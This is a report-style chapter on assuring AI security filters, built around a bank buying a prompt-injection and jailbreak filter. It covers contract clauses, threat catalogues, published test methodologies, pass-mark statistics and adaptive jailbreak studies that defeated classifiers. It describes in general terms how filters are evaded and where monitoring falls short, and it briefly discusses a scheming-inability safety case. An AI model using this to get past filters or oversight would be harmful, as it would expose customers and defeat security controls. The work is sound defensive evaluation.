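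The second obstacle was the level of harm. DeepMind's case covered "severe harm" without defining it, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had pointed out. The reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was $10 million and no deaths. An accident that cost $50 million would have exceeded RobotCorp's limit but fallen far below the reviewers' threshold.

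Third, objections to the argument remained unresolved, including some that DeepMind had raised itself. The external review challenged the premise that severe harm requires stealth. Its counterexamples included the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

The RobotCorp team withdrew the assumption about oversight. No one had attached a number to it, so no measurement could have shown it to be wrong. They replaced it with a testable claim that RobotCorp's own code checks would catch at least a set share of deliberately planted harmful changes, with a tolerable number of false alarms. The claim applied only to a named model version with its supporting software and permissions, and any update would require new tests. The team had not yet set the share or gathered the evidence, so they limited RobotCorp's decision to whether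 to fund further work on the controls.

The trial is modest evidence. It was a role-play about one safety case, which DeepMind had not written for customers and may have intended only as research. Stephen Barrett also led the external review, so the two critiques are not independent. But the main finding doesn't depend on how the role-play went, because anyone can read the claim, see that it assumes Google's oversight, and check whether a customer receives that oversight.

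### What a supplier should ship

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply three things with a model. The first is a set of application conditions like those in EN 50129, with the assumptions behind the claim and the customer's duties. The second is an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, with enough reliability data for the customer to judge the consequences. The third is a set of capability test results, presented in a way that helps the customer decide how capable an adversary its controls must withstand. These results should apply to an identified configuration.

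This list was written for models, and each item changes for a filter. Application conditions become more specific, because a filter's results can depend on a threshold or on whether retrieved documents accompany the message. The failure analysis should cover timeouts, overlong text and unsupported languages, as well as the miss rate for each threat class. It should also describe known successful attacks. Vendor A may not want to publish those, but it could show them to customers under a confidentiality agreement.

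The capability data differ most from those in RobotCorp's case. There the adversary was the model itself, so tests of the model showed what the controls might face. The adversary of the bank's filter is a customer, or someone who plants text in a document. Vendor A should therefore report how hard its testers tried: how many attempts they made, whether they saw the filter's scores, and whether they could revise a message after a refusal.

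Filters can also depend on oversight that the customer doesn't buy. Suppose vendor A tests its filter in a demonstration system that suspends an account after three blocked messages. Few testers get past the filter, partly because they run out of attempts. If the bank installs the filter without the suspension rule, it gets only part of the defence that vendor A tested.

### A contract for the bank's filter

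The following contract is for the bank's input filter. The figures are invented, and in this example vendor A has tested more messages than in the earlier one.

| Clause | Terms | Can the bank check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Filter 4.2 with policy file 7. Vendor A gives 30 days' notice of any change. | Partly. The service reports a version number, which the bank must trust. |
| Threshold | 0.5, set in the bank's own configuration. | Yes. |
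| Languages and length | English and Polish, up to 1,000 words. For anything else, the filter returns "not covered" instead of a verdict. | Yes, with test messages. |
| Text the filter must see | The customer's latest message, complete and unaltered, without retrieved documents. | Yes, in its own software. |
| Misses | At most 10% of requests for another customer's data and 20% of jailbreaks, in each language, with 95% confidence, for messages collected as described in an annex. | Partly, by running its own attacks. |
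| False positives | At most 4% of harmless messages, with 95% confidence. | Yes, by reviewing blocked messages. |
| Timeout | A verdict within half a second for 99.9% of messages. Otherwise the filter returns an error, never "safe". | Yes, by overloading or disconnecting a test copy. |
| Logging | Each verdict comes with its score, threshold and version. Vendor A deletes message texts after 30 days. | The log, yes. The deletion, no. |
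| Test data | Vendor A did not train the filter on the test messages and has disclosed all the weaknesses it knows of. | No. |
| Exclusions | Images, encoded text, and attacks spread over several messages. | Not applicable. |
| The bank's duties | Send every message to the filter before the model receives it. Withhold the message after an error or a "not covered" result. Review a sample of blocked messages each week. | Yes. |

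The "not covered" result matters because a contract gives no assurance when its assumptions fail. Without that result, the filter would return an ordinary-looking verdict on a message in Spanish, and the bank wouldn't know that no test results supported it. The timeout clause applies the same idea to overload.

The bank can also choose how firmly to enforce its own duties. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of software that calls language models, grades constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. At the lowest level, the program gives the model a rule but never checks that it was followed. At the next, code checks for violations and rejects or repairs them. At the highest, the model can't break the rule because it lacks the ability to, for example when it has no access to a tool. By analogy, the bank could tell its developers to route every message through the filter,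 or add code that rejects any message without a verdict. Better still, it could remove every network connection to the model except the one through the filter, so that a forgetful developer can't bypass it.

How the bank buys the filter affects which clauses it must take on trust. If vendor A runs the filter as a cloud service, the bank can resend a fixed set of messages each day and look for changed scores, but this may miss a small update. If the bank downloads the filter and runs it on its own servers, it can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one in the contract. No similar check would reveal whether vendor A trained on the filter's test messages, so the bank has to trust vendor A or an outside body that has inspected the vendor's records.

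The bank can check the false-positive rate far more easily than the miss rate, although the two look alike in the contract. The filter wrongly blocks roughly 300 messages a day, as worked out earlier, so a week of reviews will give a good estimate of the false-positive rate. The two or three daily misses are scattered among almost 9,700 allowed messages, and an employee who read 500 of those messages every day would find a miss about once every eight days. To check the miss rate in a reasonable time, the bank has to send the filter harmful messages of its own, and it needs to know which attacks the annex covers in order to write them.

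## Turning a threat catalogue into a test plan

The contract for the bank's filter limits the share of jailbreaks it may miss, but only for messages collected as an annex describes. Testers writing such an annex usually start from a threat catalogue, a structured list of attacks and harms that other people have compiled, because if they invented attacks from scratch, they would mostly include ones they already knew. How much the bank learns from the resulting test depends on what the catalogue contains and how the testers turn its entries into test cases.

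### What the catalogues count as a threat

OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of web security flaws, also publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs), most recently updated in August (OWASP, 2026). The definitions in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* show that these risks include techniques, weaknesses and harms. Prompt injection is a technique, and OWASP's definition covers instructions in a user's own messages as well as in planted text. Excessive agency is a weakness of the host, which gives the model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. Sensitive information disclosure is a harm. One incident can involve all three. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a document that causes a bank's assistant, which can read more accounts than it needs to, to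 leak a customer's balance. A tester who writes one case per entry may therefore test the same incident three times.

OWASP ranks the entries mainly by a vote among practitioners. For the 2026 edition it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave this record a quarter of the weight, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the document. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare or victims seldom reported them. Misinformation ranked low in the vote but high in the incident record. A bank shouldn't use the ranking to decide how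 many test cases each entry gets, since its own exposure may be quite different.

OWASP first published a separate list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. It covers models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions, while the LLM list treats the model as one component of an application. The test plan for the bank's assistant needs to cover both lists once the assistant can send payments.

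MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base that groups attackers' techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting initial access or evading defences. MITRE grades each technique by the evidence behind it, starting with "feasible" for one that has worked in a research setting. A tester could use these grades to prioritise known attacks over speculative ones. ATLAS covers adversaries, so it doesn't naturally cover errors that occur without one, such as an assistant quoting the wrong mortgage fee to an honest customer.

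MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, sorts hazards by the kind of harmful content, such as hate speech, help with violent crimes, and specialised advice on subjects like finance or medicine. The categories don't depend on how the user obtained the content, and they aren't meant to cover leaked passwords or hijacked tools.

Each jailbreak test message needs a harmful request and a technique for disguising it. A tester could pair every harm on one list with every technique on another, but the number of combinations grows as quickly as it did with languages and message lengths.

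### From an entry to a test

Before testing vendor A's input filter against an entry in OWASP's list, a tester should check that the filter could do anything about that threat. The filter can't stop data poisoning, which corrupts a model during training, before any customer writes a message. It can't fix excessive agency either, because the remedy is to take permissions away from the assistant. The entry for sensitive information disclosure does apply, since customers may ask the assistant for someone else's data.

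The entry still doesn't identify whose data needs protecting, or what counts as a failure. The tester has to add that:

| Decision | For the bank's input filter |
|---|---|
| Asset | Customers' balances and payment records |
| Harm | One customer learns another's balance or payments |
| Pass on an attack | The filter blocks the message before the model receives it |
| Classes of attack | Plain requests, false claims of authority, disguised or translated requests |
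| Harmless look-alikes | A joint account holder's question about the account, a question about how the bank protects data |
| Pass on a look-alike | The filter allows the message |
| Left out | Requests spread over several messages, which the contract excludes |

The definition of a pass needs care. The tester could plant a fictitious customer in the bank's test database and count a pass whenever that customer's balance doesn't appear in the reply. This is easy to check automatically, but the filter would also pass if it missed the attack and the model refused to answer. That may be the right criterion for the bank's approval of the whole assistant, but a certificate on the filter would be crediting it for the model's refusal, and a different model might answer.

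Look-alikes are harmless messages that resemble attacks. Without them, a filter could pass the test by blocking every message that mentions another person's account. They also require the bank to settle its policy, because nobody can label a joint account holder's question until the bank has decided what joint account holders may see.

The tester then withholds some cases from vendor A. The vendor needs a few examples to understand the requirement, but if it sees the whole set, it can train the filter on those messages. The tester should also withhold a whole class of attack, such as one way of disguising a request, because individual withheld messages may be rewordings of the published ones. If the filter catches 95% of attacks from the classes vendor A has seen and 70% from the withheld class, the 70% figure is the better guide to how it will handle a new kind of attack. But vendor A can't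 dispute a wrong label on a message it has never seen, so the tester needs someone independent to check the labels.

### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

The testing company SecureIQLab published its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* in March 2026. It is a full public example of a test plan built on a threat catalogue, with scenarios based on OWASP's 2025 list. SecureIQLab considered 18 products for the test, including several that the bank might buy.

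Of the 32 scenarios, 24 involve attack or misuse: eight at the input, 13 at the output and three in document retrieval. They include direct prompt injection, oversized prompts that waste computing power, and citations the model has made up. The other eight use harmless traffic, some of which closely resembles an attack. For example, the product should block payment card numbers but allow another kind of 16-digit number, and it should stop malicious commands but let an engineer ask what a command does. None of the eight is a legitimate tool call, so the plan could show that a product allows dangerous actions but not that it blocks useful ones.

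SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings. This makes the comparison fair and matches how many companies first run a product. But the bank's contract fixes a threshold of 0.5 and a particular policy file. If vendor A's defaults differ, the results are for a configuration that the bank doesn't run.

The host is a stand-in made up of one or more applications with synthetic documents, invented personal data and planted values that reveal a leak. In SecureIQLab's diagram, the application sends the product the customer's query and the retrieved context, but the bank's contract requires the filter to receive the latest message without retrieved documents. Added documents can change a guard model's verdict, so the bank would need to repeat at least the input tests in its own format.

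SecureIQLab's plan does not identify the host model, which its diagram labels only as an "LLM Stack". The omission matters little when the product blocks a message before the model sees it, but much more when the product checks the model's output, because the model has to produce something harmful before the product can catch it. A cautious model would give the output filter few chances to fail. Anyone who wanted to repeat the test, or to compare its host model with the bank's, would need the model's name and version.

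By contrast, LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) names its example model, Qwen 3 32B, and reports how many attacks the model resists without a guardrail. The figure with the guardrail comes from sending the attack prompts to the guardrail alone, so the model affects only the first figure. LatticeFlow AI also measured false positives differently, using random samples of ordinary conversations, coding questions and other everyday requests. A buyer needs results from both ordinary traffic and look-alikes. Ordinary traffic gives a better estimate of how many customers a filter will disturb. Look-alikes show where the filter goes wrong, but they are too rare among real messages to predict a daily total.

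Some of SecureIQLab's scenarios test the host application as much as the product. One checks whether the application correctly encodes web code the model has written, and another whether it handles database queries safely before running them. If the stand-in application does this well, the result may be no evidence of how well the product works, and the bank can't assume that its own software has the same safeguards.

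The test excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. One scenario covers excessive agency, but SecureIQLab limits it to unsafe plugin calls and excludes the rest of the agent system. If vendor A sells its tool-call monitor as a separate product, the bank will learn nothing about it from this test. No scenario tests for compromised suppliers either, although supply chain risk was third on OWASP's 2025 list.

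### Hidden cases and documented features

NSS Labs (2026) announced its methodology in April and organised it by what a product should do. Its eight dimensions include resistance to prompt injection, prevention of data theft, control of tool calls, resilience, and integration with different models. It therefore covers agents. NSS Labs runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations, and vendors do not see all of them beforehand.

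The number of attack variations in a test doesn't show how many kinds of attack it covers. If a program generates 100,000 variations by rewording 50 basic attacks, the test precisely estimates how well a component handles those 50 but gives little information about a 51st. A buyer should ask how many distinct classes of attack the variations cover, and whether NSS Labs hides any whole class from vendors.

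NSS Labs tests each product only on features that its vendor has publicly documented. This avoids penalising an input filter for failing to inspect tool calls, but two products can get different tests. Suppose vendor A documents protection against planted instructions in retrieved documents and fails a quarter of those cases, while vendor B doesn't claim the feature. B's report may look cleaner even though B offers no such protection. A buyer has to compare the lists of tested features before comparing any scores.

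Integration with different models is the dimension most relevant to the bank's problem, because the bank plans to change models. The phrase could mean that a product connects to several models, or that it catches the same attacks whichever model it guards. Only the second meaning would help the bank reuse its evidence when it changes models.

### What a pass does not cover

A pass supports a claim about the threats that the tester turned into cases. To see how far that is from a claim about all threats, let c be the share of the bank's harmful messages that belong to tested kinds. If the filter misses a share m of those and a share u of the rest, its overall miss rate is

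c × m + (1 − c) × u

Suppose 80% of the attacks sent to the bank are of kinds listed in the catalogue (c), and the filter misses 10% of those (m). Its overall miss rate is 8% if it catches every other attack and 28% if it catches none of them. The test measures m, but it can't measure u, the miss rate on attacks outside the catalogue. And c depends on what attackers send to the bank, not on how many catalogue entries the tester covered.

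Some of the uncovered threats fall between catalogue entries. For example, a share tip from the bank's assistant may be accurate and still break the rules on investment advice. Such a tip isn't misinformation, an attack or a data leak, so OWASP's list has no obvious entry for it, although MLCommons' category of specialised advice comes close. Comparing two catalogues can reveal such a gap, and the bank's complaints file may reveal others.

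Other gaps lie within a single entry. SecureIQLab has one scenario for prompt injection disguised by foreign languages, encodings or substituted characters. Each of these is a large family, and a filter that catches attacks in two encodings and five languages may miss them in others. Another scenario covers fabricated citations, which are only one form of misinformation and probably not the one most likely to harm a customer who asks about fees. The tester has to write more varied cases and report results for each family, since a second catalogue won't help here.

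Labels can hide gaps of this kind. LatticeFlow AI links its assessment of prompt injection and jailbreaks to three ATLAS techniques and three OWASP entries, including sensitive information disclosure. The attacks all come from one dataset, in which people tried to make a model say "access granted" without the right code. This is a reasonable test of whether an attacker can override instructions but a weak test of whether a filter protects customers' records, even though a coverage chart based on the labels would mark sensitive information disclosure as covered.

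Finally, the catalogue changes. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives a count of 66 techniques for the September 2025 version. By November there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes updates monthly.

SecureIQLab planned to publish its results on 20 July 2026, two weeks before OWASP replaced the list its tests were based on. In the new list, "hidden context exposure" replaces the entry for leaked system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model. Invicti explains that the new entry also covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else given to the model but not shown to the user, so SecureIQLab's three scenarios on system prompts cover only part of it. SecureIQLab's plan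 already mixed editions of the list in March, with an appendix that maps two scenarios to "training data poisoning" and "model denial of service", names from an earlier OWASP list.

A test report should therefore give the edition of each catalogue it uses. Invicti notes that OWASP now does this in an appendix that maps its ten risks to fixed versions of nine other frameworks. But test cases can go out of date even when the edition is current. Attackers may find a new way to disguise a request without the catalogue needing a new entry, and vendors may train on old test messages once they have leaked. Both problems affect how long a certificate should last.

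### Can a finite set of guardrails be enough?

Work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) appears to rule out closing all these gaps with a longer list. In a June 2026 announcement, NIST quotes its scientist Apostol Vassilev as saying that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The claim comes from a paper published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

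Vassilev's proof concerns a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only if someone supplies a valid proof of it. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, the statement is "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so if there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true for some of them.

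Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some such x. A short program could then go through all pairs of prompts and proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output that prompt. The program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. But it would output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So for large n the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even where it is true. A second theorem extends the argument to prompts of limited length.

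This establishes less than NIST's headline claim. The unprovable truth is about the length of programs that print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without proving it. The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every message and so lets no attack through. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The conclusion that some prompt will evade any given policy appears after the theorem and doesn't follow from it.

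The conclusion may still be true of every useful filter. Vassilev gives a more persuasive reason for it: people can disguise intent through metaphor, role play, ambiguous phrasing or a gradual change of subject, in far more ways than anyone can list. This argument rests on experience and fits the record of successful jailbreaks, but it isn't a mathematical proof. Neither argument gives a failure rate or a method for finding the prompts that get through, so the bank can't use either to determine whether vendor A's filter misses 2% of attacks or 40%.

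Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a more carefully limited result about a different task, in which a gatekeeper reads a program written by an AI assistant and decides whether to let it run. A program might search for a solution to a mathematical puzzle and perform a forbidden action only if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If a finite set of checkable rules could approve every safe program and no unsafe one, we could use it to determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Pérez-Acle states that the theorems are about the worst case and do not give a probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from specially constructed cases and was not typical.

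The bank's tool-call monitor has an easier task than this gatekeeper. It checks each payment request just before the payment happens, so it doesn't have to predict everything a program might ever do, and a finite rule such as the £500 limit can decide each request. Nobody has a comparable rule for "no harmful message gets past the filter".

NIST recommends that companies keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Vassilev aims to make a new attack require more resources than the attacker has. A catalogue-based test can help by making sure that easy, well-known attacks no longer work. The defensible wording for vendor A's certificate is that filter 4.2, at a stated threshold, met its limits on named classes of attack from a dated edition of a catalogue. The bank would then know which attacks it still has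 to test for itself.

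## Running the tests and setting the pass mark

Before anyone can certify that vendor A's filter met its limits, someone has to decide how many attacks to run, how many misses to allow, and whether the tester may revise an attack after the filter blocks it. The same filter can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### How many tests a claim needs

If a filter's true miss rate is p and a tester runs n attacks, chosen independently at random from the attacks that matter, the chance that the filter catches all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester can rule out every miss rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that remains is the 95% upper bound:

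p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attacks run, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95% means that a filter whose true miss rate is above the bound would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. It isn't the probability that this filter is good enough, which would also depend on what the bank knew about the filter beforehand.

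Supporting a claim of a miss rate ten times lower takes ten times as many attacks and more accurate labels. If 1% of 3,000 "harmful" test messages are really harmless, a perfect filter will correctly allow those 30 messages and appear to have a miss rate of 1%. A tester who wants to support a claim of 0.1% therefore has to check almost every label by hand.

### Allowing some misses

The bank's contract allows the filter to miss at most 10% of requests for another customer's data, with 95% confidence. A clean run of 29 attacks is enough to support that. But a filter that really misses 5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 attacks without a miss. Longer tests that allow a few misses are fairer to the vendor:

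| Attacks | Misses allowed | Chance that a filter with a 5% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% |
| 154 | 9 | 76% |

All three tests protect the bank equally well, since a filter that misses 10% or more of attacks passes each test at most 5% of the time. The extra attacks mainly protect vendor A from an unlucky failure. The contract applies the limit separately to English and Polish, so the tester has to run the test once in each language. Even with 154 attacks per language, a filter that misses 5% in both passes both tests only 57% of the time.

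Retests weaken the bank's protection. A filter right at the 10% limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but if vendor A can resubmit it, the chance of passing within five attempts is about 23%. A certificate should therefore state how many attempts came before the pass. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), the plan with 32 scenarios, allows limited retesting after a vendor has shown that the product was wrongly configured. This restriction is sensible because it requires a reason for retesting other than an unlucky result.

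The tester also has to fix the filter's threshold before the test. If vendor A tries ten thresholds on the test messages and reports the best one, it has fitted the filter to those messages, and the bounds above no longer hold.

### Rewordings of the same attack

The formula assumes independent tests. Ten rewordings of one attack are not independent, because a filter will probably catch most of them or miss most of them, depending on whether it recognises the attack.

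Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. They estimate an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry about as much information:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In a test of a filter, m is the number of variants of each basic attack, and ρ is the correlation between the filter's results on variants of the same basic attack. The correlation is 0 if those results are independent and 1 if the filter always catches all the variants of an attack or misses them all.

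A test might consist of 30 basic attacks with ten variants each. Let ρ be the correlation between results on variants of the same attack. If the filter catches all 300 and ρ is 0, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 55 and the bound rises to roughly 5%. If ρ is 1, the tester has only 30 independent cases and the bound is 9.5%. Similarly, 100,000 variations of 50 basic attacks may support a bound no lower than about 6% for new kinds of attack.

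A run with no misses gives the tester no way to estimate ρ, because only misses can show whether failures cluster. The tester can estimate ρ from a weaker filter's misses on the same attacks, or assume that ρ is 1. Assuming 1 is safer, but the tester must then find about 3,000 distinct attacks to show a miss rate of at most 0.1%.

Running the same message repeatedly adds even less. SecureIQLab runs each test case several times for consistency, which is useful when a product's verdicts vary from run to run. But if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, ten runs provide no more information than one.

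### When attacks are rare

The bank's filter would already block far more harmless messages than harmful ones, and the imbalance grows as attacks become rarer. On a service that receives a million requests, 100 of them hostile, a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests will produce:

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 true alarms
- 0.01 × 999,900 = about 10,000 false alarms

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. At two minutes per alarm, staff would spend more than 300 hours to find 95 attacks. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five true alarms, so the service would gain far more from reducing false positives. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. To support that rate, the tester would need to run about 31,500 harmless messages with no false alarms.

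A second filter could recheck the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because a harmless message that looks enough like an attack to set off one filter may well set off another. The tester can check whether they are related by running the second filter on the messages that the first one flagged.

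The harm from false positives also depends on what the host does with an alarm. If the host blocks flagged requests, it refuses about 10,000 people who did nothing wrong. If it only sends them for review, it refuses nobody, but the 95 attacks go ahead while staff work through the queue.

### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

A tester who runs a fixed set of attacks measures the filter's average performance on that set. An adaptive tester revises the attacks based on how the filter responds, which gives a result closer to the worst case. Even a good tester has limited skill and time, and so may still miss the worst case.

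A fixed test set and an adaptive tester can give very different miss rates. A filter might catch every attack of nine kinds but only half the attacks of a tenth. It would miss 5% of a fixed set with equal numbers of each kind, but an adaptive tester who discovers the weakness would use only the tenth kind and succeed half the time. Once a wording works, an attacker can reuse it until the vendor updates the filter.

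*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Some commercial filters might do better, because many of these defences were research prototypes and the attackers had ample resources. But the results are strong evidence that a low miss rate on a fixed test set is little help to a buyer in predicting how well a filter will withstand a determined attacker.

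Anthropic has published both kinds of result for its constitutional classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the early tests, in which Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single approach that works on many different forbidden questions. The participants had to get detailed answers to ten such questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and few buyers would accept it at that setting.

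Anthropic then built a version that refused less and tested it on a fixed set of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration for about a week, with eight levels that each had a forbidden question. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed all eight levels, at least one with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration showed that, given a week, a few people out of several hundred could defeat the filter on every question. A bank that had read only the 4.4% figure might have expected the filter to fail only occasionally.

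Cunningham and colleagues later put Anthropic's exchange classifier through over 1,700 hours of adversarial testing. No attack got answers to all eight target questions with detail comparable to an unprotected model's, and the system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. That is a better result at a much more practical refusal rate. The formula for clean runs doesn't apply to these hours, though, because it assumes independent tests, and a tester may spend all day revising one idea.

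The effort human testers need to break a component may also be a poor guide to what automated attacks can do. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, report that a fully automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. Many of the attack's requests were flagged during its search, so the researchers suggest monitoring patterns across requests as well as judging each one. A test report could therefore include the number of blocked attempts before the first success. If the bank's assistant suspends an account after three blocked messages, an attack that needs thousands of blocked attempts would also need many accounts.

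The institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer should assemble such evidence. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and who might try to get past them, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they meet the requirement, and plans how to reassess them after release. The developer also explains why the evidence and the plan are good enough. The document is written for developers of advanced models, but vendor A could follow the same steps. Its requirement might be that a customer with no special training, one account and 40 hours can't find a reliable way past the filter. This would fix the time and access the adaptive tester gets. Without such limits, a tester could report "no bypass found" after a single afternoon.

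Adaptive tests make products harder to compare. If testers develop different attacks for vendor A and vendor B, one tester's greater skill might explain the gap between the vendors' miss rates. In a press release, SecureIQLab (2026) argues that static test scripts fall behind too quickly. That may be right, but the company was promoting its own platform, which it says adapts its scenarios. A buyer can get comparable results and up-to-date attacks by running the same fixed set of attacks on every product, then an adaptive test with the same time, information and number of accounts for each.

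### What a score of 70 can mean

Even a carefully run test may end in a number that hides the miss rate. For its test of AI firewalls, SecureIQLab scores each attack according to whether the product blocked it and whether it logged it:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

SecureIQLab has a good reason to include logging. Its announcement, *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026), explains that a security team can't investigate an attack if the firewall blocks it silently. The bank would want to know that someone had tried 200 times to see another customer's balance, but logging those attempts wouldn't undo the leak if one succeeded.

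If every attack has equal weight, these three products have nearly the same score:

| Product | Results | Calculation | Score | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 93% blocked but not logged, 7% neither | 0.93 × 75 | 69.75 | 7% |
| Y | 70% blocked and logged, 30% neither | 0.70 × 100 | 70 | 30% |
| Z | 60% blocked and logged, 40% logged only | 0.60 × 100 + 0.40 × 25 | 70 | 40% |

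Product X stops far more attacks than the others but needs better logging, which may be easy to fix. Product Z reports every attack to the bank but lets 40% of them through. At a score of 70, the share of attacks that got through can be anywhere from 6.7% to 40%. The range narrows as scores rise, and at 97 no more than 4% can have got through.

SecureIQLab weights the cases by risk and by their relevance to businesses. This may be fairer than weighting them equally, but a buyer also needs the weights to interpret the total. The four counts for each class of attack would be more useful than any total, because the bank could apply its own weights. It might give the input filter no credit for logging alone, but give credit to a monitor that only alerts staff, because logging is that monitor's main function.

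### Published results

SecureIQLab has published test results for 12 web-protection products, which filter traffic to websites and to the interfaces programs use to exchange data. *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026), a listing by the security-testing industry association AMTSO, gives the publication date as 3 August and lists the vendors, which include Akamai, Cloudflare, F5, AWS, Microsoft and several smaller companies. The products mostly deal with ordinary web attacks, but this edition of the test also covered attacks on language models.

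Nine of the 12 products scored 100% on prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35%. SecureIQLab sent each product the same 1,608 attacks across all categories, but its announcement doesn't say how many were prompt injections. Without that number, a buyer can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate of a product that scored 100%. For 30 independent attacks, the limit would be 9.5%. The product that scored 35% may have blocked a different share of the attacks. If SecureIQLab used the same four-level scale as in its AI firewall plan, with equal weights, between 53% and 87% of the attacks got through.

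SecureIQLab reports the language-model results separately and leaves them out of the overall security score, which averaged 86.80%. A bank that chose a product by its overall score would therefore learn nothing about how it handles prompt injection. Separate scores for readiness to operate the AI protections ranged from zero to 100%.

The false-positive results also varied widely. SecureIQLab sent each product 1,452 harmless requests. Four products blocked none of them, the median was 9, and the worst product blocked 275, or 18.9%. By the formula for clean runs, a product that blocked none could have a true false-positive rate of about 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms in a million similar requests. Only 35 further harmless cases concerned language models. A product that allowed all 35 could still wrongly block up to 8% of such messages, so this part of the test is too small to show that a product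 meets the bank's 4% limit.

F5 engaged SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails, a product built specifically to protect AI systems, and says it had no part in designing or running the test. Across 19,679 attack cases in ten categories, F5 reports effectiveness of 99.3% against direct prompt injection, 99% against leaks of sensitive data and 95.7% against unsafe outputs. F5's summary gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a filter that blocked everything would score 100% in all ten categories. The summary also omits how many distinct attacks the 19,679 cases represent.

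In a separate SecureIQLab evaluation, F5 reports that its web protection scored 19% against attacks on language models by itself and 97% with AI Guardrails added. Comparing the two scores shows how much the add-on contributes beyond the existing protection. F5 also reports that the web firewall correctly allowed 93.4% of harmless traffic, but it gives no false-positive figure for the guardrails. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research group of security vendor Palo Alto Networks, measured both missed attacks and false positives when it compared the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms.

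The dedicated test of AI firewalls would tell the bank more, since SecureIQLab funds it independently. It is unclear whether the results are out, because AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 20 July as the publication date, while SecureIQLab announced that it was aiming for the Black Hat security conference. When the results appear, a buyer should check for missing products, because SecureIQLab accepts requests to withdraw on limited grounds, even after testing, and lists such a product as "Tested, not published." NSS Labs was collecting comments on its competing methodology until 15 May.

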